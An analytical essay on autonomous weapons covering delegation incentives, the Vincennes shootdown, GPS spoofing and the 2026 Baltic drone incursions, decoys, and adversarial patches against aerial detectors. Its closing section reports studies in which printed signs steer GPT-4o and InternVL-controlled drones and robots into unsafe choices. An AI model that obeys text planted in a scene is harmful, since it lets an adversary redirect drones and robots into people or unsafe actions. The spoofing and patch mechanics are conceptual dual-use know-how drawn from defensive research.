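If human supervision slows weapons down, a force that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't, and a state may abandon supervision for fear that a rival already has. *When Speed Kills*, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, examines how autonomous weapons could affect arms races and the stability of deterrence in this way. Neither side can easily check whether the other has abandoned supervision, because a weapon that needs approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software. Each side therefore has a reason to assume that the other has delegated decisions to its weapons and to do the same, even if both would prefer to keep people in charge.

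Suppose a state values the outcome at 3 if both sides keep people in charge, 2 if it alone delegates to machines, 1 if both delegate and 0 if only its rival does. Delegating alone is worth less than 3 because the state's own weapons may cause accidents. If p is the probability that the rival has delegated, keeping people in charge is worth 3 × (1 − p) on average, and delegating is worth 2 × (1 − p) + p. Delegating is the better choice once p exceeds one half. Two states that both want supervision could therefore both abandon it because each fears the other has. If delegating alone were worth 4, the state would delegate whatever it believed about its rival.

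In a seminar summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz pointed out that a military fighting at machine speed can win a conflict faster but also lose it faster. A government that fears a quick defeat has more reason to prepare its weapons to act without human approval.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) takes a more qualified view of AI in nuclear forces. He now treats speed as one risk among several and writes that there is too little evidence for an empirical verdict. He expects a state to take fewer dangerous risks with AI if it is confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability). In the example above, such a state would lose less by being slower. If it valued that outcome at 0.8 instead of 0, it would delegate only if it thought its rival was more than 83% likely to have done so.

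Horowitz also acknowledges that the risks of AI could make leaders more cautious. Armed forces are often conservative about new technology. The US Navy, for example, has had the Aegis system for decades and still normally requires a person to act, even though Aegis can fire without approval.

### When a faster decision gains little

In many engagements, the weapon's travel time matters far more than the time people take to decide. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second needs more than eight minutes to cover 25 km. With the other values in the formula unchanged, a person would have about 405 seconds. Replacing an operator who needs 20 seconds with software that needs one second would make little difference. An intercontinental missile takes around half an hour to arrive, and a government's deciding sooner to retaliate does not delay the missile.

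The pressure to delegate is therefore strongest at short range and in attacks that take effect almost immediately, such as cyberattacks or laser strikes. Slow weapons can create the same pressure if many arrive at once. If 40 drones arrive together and one person has to approve each shot, 405 seconds leaves only about ten seconds per drone.

Automation can also give people more time. If software classified the 900-metre-per-second missile in one second instead of five, the operator would have 12 seconds instead of eight. Earlier detection helps much more. If a radar aircraft reported the missile 100 km away, the operator would have about 92 seconds by the same formula. The extra time improves supervision only if commanders use it for checking, and they might prefer to use it for a second shot.

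This objection weakens the case for delegating decisions in general, but it doesn't solve the problem of a lone ship that first sees a sea-skimming missile at 25 km. In that case, the realistic choices are to authorise automatic fire in advance within narrow limits or to accept a greater risk of losing the ship.

### The Vincennes

People who have more time and accurate data may still use them badly. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first Aegis ships, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian fighters also used that airfield, and the airliner was flying towards the ship.

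In the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained that the long range of the Aegis radar normally gives operators extra time, but that a nearby airfield takes much of this advantage away. After learning of the aircraft, the captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. He wanted to fire before it came within range to launch a missile and while he still had room for another shot.

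One of the ship's guns had also jammed, and Rogers ordered a full turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which made the ship heel sharply. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, one team in the command centre was trying to sink the boats while another tried to identify the aircraft.

Early on, an operator on the second team saw a military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. Investigators thought the equipment might have picked up another aircraft, because the operator had aimed the query at the area around the airfield, and the query area did not follow the airliner unless the operator moved it by hand. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room challenged the identification.

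Then, with the airliner between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, the sailor who passed on its altitude reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, when it was in fact climbing. Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. His two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

Later analysis of the ship's data showed that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensors had recorded the flight accurately. This finding comes from the Navy's own inquiry, and Crowe placed the main blame on Iran, but it also made the crew's mistake harder to excuse and contradicted Crowe's first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said the airliner was diving outside its normal air corridor, while the inquiry found that it was climbing inside it.

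Investigators never fully explained the false altitude reports. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, though they may not have concluded this independently. The displays probably did not help, and Crowe recommended that the large screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy planned to modify the displays and give operators psychological tests.

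Software that read the altitude directly would not have made the same mistake, but it might still have fired. Crowe thought that even without the F-14 identification, the crew would have kept treating the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". The aircraft was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings, and Aegis was not designed to distinguish types of aircraft. A doctrine statement that relied on course, distance and the lack of a friendly reply could also have matched the airliner, though one that required the aircraft to be descending would not have.

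## False navigation signals

The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data, but an enemy can also falsify the data. Satellite navigation signals are easy to falsify. In 2026, 39 Ukrainian drones on their way to attack Russia entered Estonia instead, and Estonian officials think Russian interference with navigation signals diverted at least some of them.

### How a receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. A receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to calculate its distance from the satellite. The signal takes about 0.07 seconds to arrive, and an error of a millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by 300 metres.

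Few drones carry a clock that accurate, so the receiver treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown besides its three coordinates. It therefore needs at least four satellites, each of which supplies one equation:

c × (arrival time − sending time) = distance to the satellite + c × clock error

Here c is the speed of light, and the clock error is how far the receiver's clock runs ahead. If every signal arrived a millionth of a second late, the receiver would set its clock wrong but still find the right position. To create a false position, a spoofer has to vary the delays from satellite to satellite to match those a receiver would measure at that position.

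Anyone with the skill can imitate civil GPS signals, because their format is public and they contain nothing that proves their origin. Todd Humphreys, who directs a navigation laboratory at the University of Texas, told the US House of Representatives in 2012 that civil GPS signals resemble Monopoly money, which has a detailed design but no protection against forgery. The signals are also very weak after travelling some 20,000 km, so a modest transmitter on the ground can overpower them. The US military encrypts its GPS signals, which makes them much harder to forge, but an enemy can still jam them.

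A sophisticated spoofer first transmits copies that match the real signals at the drone's antenna. It makes the copies stronger until the receiver follows them, then gradually changes their timing, so the reported position drifts without jumping. A cruder spoofer overpowers the real signals with false ones. The reported position may then jump, but Humphreys testified that few civil systems checked for this.

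### What the drone does next

Jamming leaves a drone without a satellite position, which its software can easily detect. Depending on its programming, the drone may land, circle or continue with its other sensors. Spoofing gives the drone a position that looks valid, so it keeps flying and corrects an error that does not exist. For example, if a drone is flying north along its route and false signals place it 2 km too far east, the autopilot steers west until the reported position is back on the route. The drone is then actually 2 km west of the route.

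A drone that flies to fixed coordinates would then strike the wrong place. An autonomous weapon would search the wrong ground for targets, because its permitted area would shift by the same error.

From the ground, it can be hard to tell whether a drone has suffered jamming or spoofing, because a jammed drone also strays. It has to estimate its position from its last reliable fix, its speed and its heading. A constant heading error carries it further off course with every kilometre:

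sideways error = distance flown × sin(heading error)

| Heading error | After 100 km | After 300 km | After 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 1.7 km | 5 km | 17 km |
| 3 degrees | 5 km | 16 km | 52 km |
| 5 degrees | 9 km | 26 km | 87 km |

Wind can do the same. A drone flying at 50 metres per second that cannot measure a steady crosswind of 5 metres per second will drift 100 km sideways over 1,000 km. With a working satellite signal, the autopilot keeps steering back to the route, so these errors do not build up. A drone that loses the signal only for the last 100 km of that flight will miss by about a tenth as much as one that never had it.

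### The Texas experiments

On 19 June 2012, Humphreys's group took control of a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, *Drone Hack*, 2012). The target was a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone about 1.5 metres long and typical of those police forces used. Its software combined GPS data with readings from an altimeter, a magnetic sensor and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.

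The drone hovered 15 to 18 metres above the ground, and the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away. The false signals made the drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot made it dive. A safety pilot took over when it was about three metres above the ground.

The altimeter did not prevent the dive. The software used it instead of GPS for height, but still took vertical speed from GPS, and a false speed was enough to bring the drone down. The receiver also had a standard check that rejects any signal inconsistent with the others, but the false signals were consistent with one another.

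Shepard and his co-authors say they tested the drone as sold. In Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), the manufacturer says the drone's mode for flying without GPS was off during the test. Both statements could be true, but the result does not show how the drone would have performed with that mode on.

The group developed the theory further in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014). They count a drone as captured when the spoofer can eventually dictate the position and velocity that the drone's software calculates. A covert attack must also avoid triggering an alarm in the GPS receiver or in the software that compares GPS with the other sensors. In a field test, they captured a helicopter drone and gained rudimentary control of it, but the navigation errors became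 unrecoverable and the drone crashed.

Steering a captured drone is harder than capturing it. The autopilot is responding to a false position, so the spoofer has to know the drone's true position to within metres and predict how the autopilot will react. Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make a drone crash but difficult to control it precisely.

The drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, objected at the 2012 hearing that the Texas team had attacked a low, hovering drone with few safeguards, and that spoofing would be much harder in real conditions. This is a good reason to doubt that an enemy could easily steer a fast drone to a chosen spot. But an army defending a port only needs the drone to miss. Humphreys testified that a spoofer who just wants to confuse a drone and does not mind being detected does not need to know where the drone is.

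### Iran's claim about the RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance drone. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer studying the captured aircraft claimed that Iranian specialists had jammed its link to its operators and then spoofed its GPS. He said that the drone landed in Iran while its software showed it at its base in Afghanistan, and that its underside was damaged because the two sites differed in altitude by a few metres.

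US officials blamed a malfunction but could not explain how Iran had acquired the drone intact. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted the engineer's story. Shepard and his co-authors also call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have used encrypted military signals. They mention a conjecture that Iran jammed the military signals and spoofed the civil ones, which could explain the capture if the drone was programmed to fall back on civil signals.

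The White Sands test is another reason to doubt the engineer's account. Six months after the capture, a specialist team controlled a small helicopter only briefly, from 620 metres away, whereas the engineer described guiding a much larger aircraft to a landing. Iran may have had better equipment, and the conjecture about civil signals is technically possible. But the only detailed evidence for spoofing is an anonymous claim from the side that gained prestige from it, and a malfunction could also explain a rough landing.

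### The Baltic incursions of 2026

In late March 2026, Ukraine attacked Primorsk and Ust-Luga, two Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. Some of its targets were as far as 1,000 km from Ukrainian territory. People chose the targets, so the strikes are evidence about navigation rather than autonomous target selection.

Three drones came down in three NATO countries within about 48 hours, according to Military Times. The first crashed in the Varėna district of Lithuania on the night of 23 March after flying over Belarus. Early on 25 March, another exploded in the Krāslava region of Latvia, and at 3:43 a.m. a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from Ust-Luga. Nobody was hurt at Auvere, and the station's output did not change. Estonia's security service identified the drone as Ukrainian. Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo, commander of the Estonian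 Defence Forces, said it was carrying explosives and was either an attack drone or a decoy, according to ERR News' *EDF commander*.

Two more drones crashed in Estonia on 31 March. An army spokesperson said Ukraine had launched them at military targets in Russia, according to Daily Maverick (2026). In European Pravda's *Pieces of unidentified drone found in Estonia* (2026), an Estonian official said the drones had most likely gone off course.

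Latvia's government resigned in May over its handling of the incursions, Japan Today reports. On 15 May, a suspected drone closed Helsinki's airport for three hours, but Finnish forces never found one. Four days later, Latvia told residents near the Russian border to go indoors, and schools there stopped national exams. There were two alerts that day, and Latvia later found no evidence that the drone behind the first had entered its airspace.

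Also on 19 May, a Romanian F-16 on a NATO training flight shot down a drone over Estonia with a single missile. Russia was jamming and spoofing GPS in the area at the time, according to the Estonian Defence Forces (*Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace*, 2026). Ukraine apologised and accused Russia of redirecting Ukrainian drones. In early June, French Rafale fighters shot down another drone over Latvia (Tricarico, *Drohnenangriffe in baltischen Staaten*, 2026). A farmer in south-eastern Estonia found drone wreckage with about 5 kg of explosive while mowing (Tricarico, 2026).

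The incursions continued into the autumn. On 27 November, a drone briefly entered Latvia, which launched an interceptor drone. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that the interceptor returned without identifying where the intruding drone came from.

In December, Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 Ukrainian drones that had entered the country on 12 days. Six had come down there, including the one the F-16 destroyed. He explains in ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) that the true number may be higher because radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

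Estonia let most of the drones pass. Merilo said in March that his forces would not shoot where there was even a slight risk of affecting Russian territory, because they wanted to avoid unintended escalation. Herem said that keeping the country's existing air defences on constant alert would take more than 1,000 people all year.

The diplomatic response was also restrained. After the March crashes, none of the three governments signalled that it would invoke NATO's Article 4 (consultation) or Article 5 (collective defence). At the United Nations, Russia accused Ukraine of preparing to launch drones from Baltic territory and threatened Latvia, WTOP reports. All three Baltic states denied letting Ukraine use their territory or airspace for attacks.

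### Redirection, side effect or route error

Nobody seriously disputes that most of these drones were Ukrainian or that Russia interferes with satellite navigation in the region, but people disagree about why the drones left their routes. Herem says in Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days* that it is impossible to identify a proven cause for each drone.

Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia redirects the drones into the Baltic states. Russia would benefit, because every stray drone seems to support its accusation that these states help Ukraine. But Ukraine has a reason to blame Russia for damage that Ukrainian drones cause. Guiding a drone to a particular building in Estonia would require the tracking and fine control that the Texas group found difficult. Sending false signals that shift drones westwards from Ust-Luga would be much easier, but from Estonia this could look like an ordinary attempt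 to protect the port.

Some evidence supports that more ordinary explanation. Estonian World's *Estonia on drone alert after airspace breach* reports that during one overnight incursion, some drones flew straight and others did not, which the Estonian military took as a sign of Russian countermeasures. The Kyiv Independent's *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* describes another drone that flew towards the Estonian city of Narva but turned back before the border. Irregular flight is consistent with spoofing, but it could also come from air defence damage or from turns that Ukrainian planners programme into the routes to avoid those defences.

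Herem also considers human or technical errors in the drones' settings. Over 1,000 km, an uncorrected heading error of three degrees would be enough to send a drone aimed at Ust-Luga to Auvere instead. Two flights are hard to explain by interference near the ports alone. The drone in Varėna crashed hundreds of kilometres short of Primorsk. Another had already crossed Lithuania and Latvia when it entered Estonia on 11 November. According to ERR News' *Defense minister*, it then continued towards Russia. Interference earlier in the flight or a mistake in the route could have diverted either drone.

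The timing of the incursions does not help much, because all three explanations predict that drones will stray during attacks on nearby ports.

Russian media offer a fourth explanation, that the Baltic states opened their airspace to Ukrainian attacks. Herem's main argument against this is that thousands of drones attacked Russian targets near Estonia, but only 39 entered the country, most of them for only minutes. If 3,000 drones took part in the attacks, 1.3% entered Estonia. Ukraine is therefore unlikely to have regularly planned routes through the country, though it may have taken an occasional shortcut. The low share also suggests that Russia either cannot reliably divert drones into Estonia or seldom tries to.

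A navigation log from a crashed drone could narrow down the cause. A loss of satellite signals would suggest jamming, and a satellite position that drifted away from the inertial estimate would suggest spoofing. If the two positions agreed and the drone followed its programmed route into Estonia, someone had probably entered the wrong route or chosen it deliberately. Herem says the surviving parts do not disprove Ukraine's statement that it never chose such routes. Even clear evidence of spoofing would not show whether Russia wanted the drone to enter Estonia or only to miss the port.

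### The drones over Poland

On the night of 10 September 2025, about two dozen Russian drones entered Poland. Polish and NATO fighters took off to intercept them, and NATO then launched Operation Eastern Sentry to strengthen its eastern border, according to Meduza's *Estonia says three Russian fighter jets violated its airspace for 12 minutes* (2025).

Estonia averaged about three drones on each day with an incursion, so two dozen in one night needs a different explanation. Suppose 400 drones had flown near Poland that night, each with an independent 1% chance of straying. About four would have crossed the border, and the chance of two dozen crossing would have been almost zero. A shared cause is much more likely, such as a planned route, a common programming error or interference that affected many drones at once, but the number of drones is not enough to tell which.

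It would also have been easier for Russia to send its own drones into Poland on purpose, because it could programme their routes. To send Ukrainian drones into Estonia, it would have to interfere with their navigation. This difference is not evidence that Russia intended its drones to enter Poland. Russian drones have also entered NATO countries in smaller numbers. In July 2025, two Gerbera drones flew into Lithuania from Belarus, and one, carrying 2 kg of explosives, reached a military training ground about 100 km inside the country.

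### Remedies and their limits

Inertial sensors do not depend on radio signals, so a spoofer cannot deceive them directly. But their errors accumulate, and many navigation systems use GPS to correct those errors. Humphreys warned that even an airliner's autopilot could therefore accept a false position if the spoofer shifted it slowly enough. Better sensors drift less, which forces the spoofer to work more slowly, but they cost more.

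A camera can correct drift in a drone's estimated position by matching the ground below with stored images. This works without a satellite signal, but clouds, darkness and snow can hide the landmarks, and open water has none. On 11 November, several Ukrainian drones circled over the Gulf of Finland, where a camera would have had little to match. A drone also has to be close enough to its estimated position to compare the right images, and an enemy who knows which landmarks it uses may be able to disguise or imitate them.

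Real navigation signals come from satellites all over the sky, while a single spoofer sends all its signals from one direction. A receiver with an antenna array can detect this by comparing the signals at each antenna, and can then filter out the spoofer's direction, which also helps against jamming. Cornell University tested a related method with a single antenna at White Sands. It detected every spoofing attempt in the trials where the team used it, with no false alarms, but Humphreys expected such receivers to cost several times more than ordinary ones. Several transmitters in different places are harder to filter out than one.

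Signal authentication adds a digital signature that a spoofer cannot forge without the secret key. Europe's Galileo system has offered this to civil users since 2025. The GPS proposals that Humphreys discussed in 2012 would have left up to five minutes between checks of each signal, long enough for a drone flying at 50 metres per second to travel 15 km. A signature confirms the source of a message but not how long it took to arrive, so an enemy can still cause a false position by recording real signals and rebroadcasting them with a delay. Authentication also does not prevent jamming.

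A drone that detects spoofing must still navigate. If it falls back on unauthenticated signals, an enemy can jam the protected ones and spoof the rest, as in the conjecture about the RQ-170. If it relies on inertial sensors, its position errors grow. Its designers could instead make it abandon the attack and land immediately, but then it would come down with its explosives wherever the interference reached it, perhaps in a country that was not part of the war.

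## Decoys and deceived image recognition

A drone with an accurate position fix can still attack the wrong object. An enemy can cause this by building a fake target, without knowing anything about the drone's software. In the summer of 2022, Ukraine set out wooden copies of the HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, for Russian surveillance drones to find. The drones transmitted the positions to Russian warships in the Black Sea. Within a few weeks the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles, according to a senior Ukrainian official quoted in The Washington Post's *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system* (2022). The newspaper saw photographs of the copies, but the missile count is Ukraine's own claim.

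Decoys can fool people as well as machines, but with an autonomous weapon, no person checks the target before it attacks. A decoy that fools one weapon will also probably fool every other weapon with the same software. The decoy has to resemble the real target to the sensor being used. A wooden launcher may fool a daylight camera, but it gives off no engine heat for a thermal camera to detect and reflects radar differently from metal.

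If the weapons attack everything their software flags, the share they waste on decoys is:

share wasted = m × q / (m × q + n × p)

If an enemy has 20 real launchers and 40 decoys, and the software flags 90% of the launchers and 60% of the decoys, the weapons would attack 18 launchers and 24 decoys, so 57% of the attacks would be wasted. Better software that flagged only 20% of the decoys would cut the waste to 31%. The enemy could undo that improvement by building 120 wooden decoys instead of 40, which may well cost less than retraining a detector.

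### From pixels to a confidence score

Other deceptions exploit the way the software recognises images. A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel, each giving the brightness of one colour. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes them through many more layers that work the same way. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures, and later ones to combinations of these, such as wheels or a gun barrel. For each region that might contain an object, the network produces a score for every category it was trained to recognise, and a final function converts the scores into confidences between 0 and 1.

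Training adjusts the network's weights until it gives the right answers on example images. A confidence of 0.95 therefore means that the region strongly resembles what the network learned to associate with "tank". The share of such regions that contain tanks may differ from 95%, especially when someone has arranged the scene to produce a high score.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. In the standard definition, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

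maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, f is the classifier, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the correct one. The limit ε keeps the change small, for instance by allowing each brightness value to change by at most 1% of its range.

Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. A very simple classifier might multiply each of the 196,608 values by a weight of plus or minus 0.001 and add up the results to get a score. If an attacker moves every value by 1% in whichever direction lowers the score, it falls by 196,608 × 0.001 × 0.01, or almost 2. That could take the classifier's confidence from 73% to 28%. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and would typically change the confidence by about a tenth of a percentage point. Real networks are more complicated,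 but the same difference explains why a detector can pass tests on images with random noise and still fail when an attacker has calculated the changes.

An enemy on the ground cannot edit the drone's camera image, but they can print a patch and lay it on a vehicle. Only the patch's area is limited, so the colours and contrast within it can be as strong as the printer allows. The pattern has to work from many angles and in different light, so designers optimise it over many images at once.

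### Attacking a model one has never seen

An army rarely has its enemy's image-recognition software, but it can train a substitute network and design a pattern to fool it. The same pattern can also fool the enemy's software, because networks trained on similar pictures rely on similar features, and a pattern that suppresses those features in one network tends to weaken them in another.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, used simulated aerial images to measure how much weaker a decal is against a network it wasn't designed for. They designed one decal for each of two networks and compared it with a plain decal of the same size. On the first network, the decal designed for it raised the success rate by 15.2 percentage points, and the other network's decal raised it by 6.0. On the second network, the decal designed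 for it raised the rate by 5.6 points, and the other raised it by 3.2. Decals designed for the other network thus had roughly 40% to 60% of the effect of those designed for the network under attack, though the researchers ran each attack only once.

If Ukrainian specialists could extract the recognition network from a captured, unencrypted computer like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone, they could design patterns against that network instead of a substitute.

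### Printed patterns on aircraft and cars

Most of the early evidence came from edited images. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) digitally placed patches on aircraft in 850 overhead images and ran the YOLOv2 detector. They measured its average precision, where 100% meant that it found every aircraft it had found without the patches, with no false alarms. A patch covering 1% of the box around each aircraft cut the score to 38%, while random noise of the same size left it at 94%. A patch four times as large cut it to 6%, but noise of that size also cut it to 52%. Patches next to the aircraft had much less effect, lowering the score to 83%, compared with 99% for noise. The team expected a printed patch to work about as well on a real aircraft, but did not test one.

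Results on real cars are more mixed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports tests on three cars filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up, in sun and shade, parked and moving. The attackers had full access to the detector, a later version of the one in the 2020 study. They tried a printed sheet of 119 by 84 centimetres on the roof and long printed strips on the ground around the car.

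In edited images, the strips worked best. They cut the detector's score for the presence of an object to 14% of its original value, while the roof sheet cut it to 27%. When both were printed, the roof sheet worked better. From 40 metres, it cut the score to between 20% and 34% of the original, while the strips cut it to 43% in one test and 75% in another. From 60 metres, the roof sheet cut the score to 21% in one test in shade, but only to 51% and 75% in two tests in sun.

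A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detector's threshold. If the car scored 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a pattern that cuts the score by three-quarters hides the car, but one that cuts it by a quarter does not. Some of the effect comes from covering up the car. In the edited images, an unoptimised random pattern on the roof lowered the score by 29%.

Shrestha and colleagues compared every optimised pattern with a plain decal of the same size. Against the four object detectors they tested, optimisation added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate, and a plain decal accounted for half to nine-tenths of the apparent success. The decals worked better against segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects.

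The researchers then printed a decal, stuck it on two die-cast model cars and photographed them from distances that corresponded to flying heights. The decal never hid a car in the 21 pairs of photographs within the range they had simulated. Its one success came in a closer shot outside that range. The 21 failures don't prove the decal useless, because at the 12% success rate found in the simulation, 21 independent trials would all fail about 7% of the time.

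The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Woo and Lee report average scores for a large sheet designed against an older detector, while Shrestha and colleagues count cars that the detector misses altogether. Together they show that a large pattern can weaken a known detector at short range, but they give little reason to expect that a small printed pattern would reliably hide a vehicle from a weapon whose detector is unknown.

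### Distance, angle, weather and a second sensor

Height matters so much because the higher the camera is, the fewer pixels cover the decal. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a decal two metres wide is 36 pixels across. At twice the height it is 18 pixels across and fills a quarter as many pixels, so its fine detail blurs. The table gives the success rates that Shrestha and colleagues found in simulation against the segmentation network they designed the decal to fool, with the camera looking almost straight down.

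| Height of camera | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

Across all heights, the rate fell from 29% when the camera was within ten degrees of vertical to zero when it was more than 60 degrees from vertical. A roof decal would therefore do little against a drone approaching low from the side. If a drone dived from above, its camera would capture the pattern more clearly as it got closer, but the drone might already have locked on by then.

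The drone also gets many chances to find its target. If a pattern hid a vehicle in 90% of video frames and the errors were independent, it would hide the vehicle in all 25 frames of one second of video only 7% of the time. In practice, neighbouring frames look alike and the errors come in runs, so the pattern would do better. It would also do better against software that requires several detections in a row before locking on.

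Bad weather makes both the patterns and the detectors less effective. In Woo and Lee's edited images, simulated rain, fog and other changes reduced the roof sheet's effect from 73% to 64%. The same changes also cut the detector's accuracy on cars with no pattern from 56% to 34%, so the weather offered some concealment. Training the patterns on images with simulated weather generally made them less effective.

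A printed pattern has little effect on radar and may have little effect on a thermal camera. Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the weapon combines the two sensors' results. For example, suppose an enemy could fool the camera 60% of the time and the thermal sensor 20% of the time, independently, both when faking a target and when hiding one. A weapon that attacks only when both sensors indicate a target would attack 12% of decoys but miss 68% of hidden vehicles. A weapon that attacks when either sensor indicates a target would miss only 12% of hidden vehicles but attack 68% of decoys. A designer who wants to spare civilians would choose the first rule and accept that the enemy can hide more easily.

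Human review helps more against false targets than against hidden vehicles. In IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argues that an enemy has the time and ability to construct these attacks, but that people can usually see through them. A person would not mistake a turtle for a rifle, for example. He would therefore keep people involved where possible. Operators can reject a false target that the software shows them, but they can't catch a vehicle it has missed because, as Adhikari and colleagues point out, software that detects nothing passes nothing on. Danks sees the same danger in intelligence systems that process far more data than people can check, especially when the sensor discards the original image.

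### Marines in a cardboard box

Fooling a detector doesn't always take mathematics. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency. For several days, Marines walked around in front of a robot so that engineers could train its software to detect people. The engineers then parked the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach and touch it undetected.

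All eight people who tried to approach the system undetected succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled as they approached, and another walked up dressed in branches stripped from a fir tree. A human guard would have noticed any of them, but they did not look like the walking people the software had learned to recognise.

Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official, and it describes one informal trial of an experimental system, so we can't infer from it how often a fielded detector would fail. The engineers could also have added somersaults and boxes to the training data. But the Marines didn't need a printer or access to the software, and they came up with several different tricks at the first attempt. An enemy can keep trying new ones throughout a war, and the developers have to collect examples of each trick after it has worked.

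### Signs that redirect a drone

Vision-language models are a newer kind of software that takes an image and a written instruction and answers in text. Researchers have begun to use them to steer drones and robots because they can deal with situations that nobody programmed in advance. These models can also read words in the scene, which gives an enemy another way to deceive them. A model may treat the words as information about the scene, or even as an order.

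Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed misleading signs in the view of two such models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL. In one task, the model had to choose a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing, and the sign falsely recommended the dangerous one. GPT-4o never chose the dangerous roof without the sign, but chose it in 73% of the images that included the sign. In another, the model had to find a particular police car from the air, and lettering on a civilian car made it pick that car instead in 92% of cases. The signs worked almost as well on GPT-4o in scenes the researchers had not used to design them, and somewhat less well on InternVL.

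The drone results come from existing images and a simulator. In the simulator, a sign diverted the drone to the dangerous roof in 92% of flights. For a physical test, the team used a small wheeled robot with another vehicle blocking its path. GPT-4o ordered the robot forward in 88% of trials with a printed sign on the other vehicle, 93% with the sign to one side, and 4% without a sign. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 54%, 42% and 17%. One of GPT-4o's answers included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended it because of the sign.

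The wording mattered more than the appearance. With poorly chosen words, even well-designed colours and placement sent the drone to the wrong roof in only 6% of images. Good wording in plain black and white raised this to 26%, and combining it with well-designed colours and placement gave the 73%. The attackers knew the model's instructions and could query it beforehand, but an enemy in war might have neither advantage.

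Later work suggests that the weakness is common. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 99 vision-language models lost an average of 26% of their accuracy when the images contained misleading text. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the weakness to how developers train such models to link pictures with words, which would make it hard to remove with a simple filter.

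Attacks that use written text still work less well at a distance or when the image is blurred. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) varied font size, rotation, blur and contrast, then used separate embedding models, which convert pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, to measure how closely each image matched the text. Attacks succeeded less often when the match was weaker. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, letters 30 centimetres tall are only about five pixels high, so a sign meant for a high-flying drone would have to be very large.

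Text can also delay a model. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines scene text that makes a robot's model reason for longer than necessary. A drone flying at 50 metres per second travels 50 metres during each second of delay.

One possible defence is to check the words against the rest of the picture. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) repeated the landing attack with a sign on a roof full of people. The protected system detected that the people contradicted the sign and selected another roof. This defence would not help if nothing visible contradicted the words, as when lettering on an ordinary car names its owner.

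Attacks that use written instructions do not work on the simple detectors in most last-mile drones, which cannot follow them. They matter more for the larger models that armed forces use to analyse images before a strike. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), language models helped to identify and prioritise targets in the war in Iran.

### General-purpose models asked to pick targets

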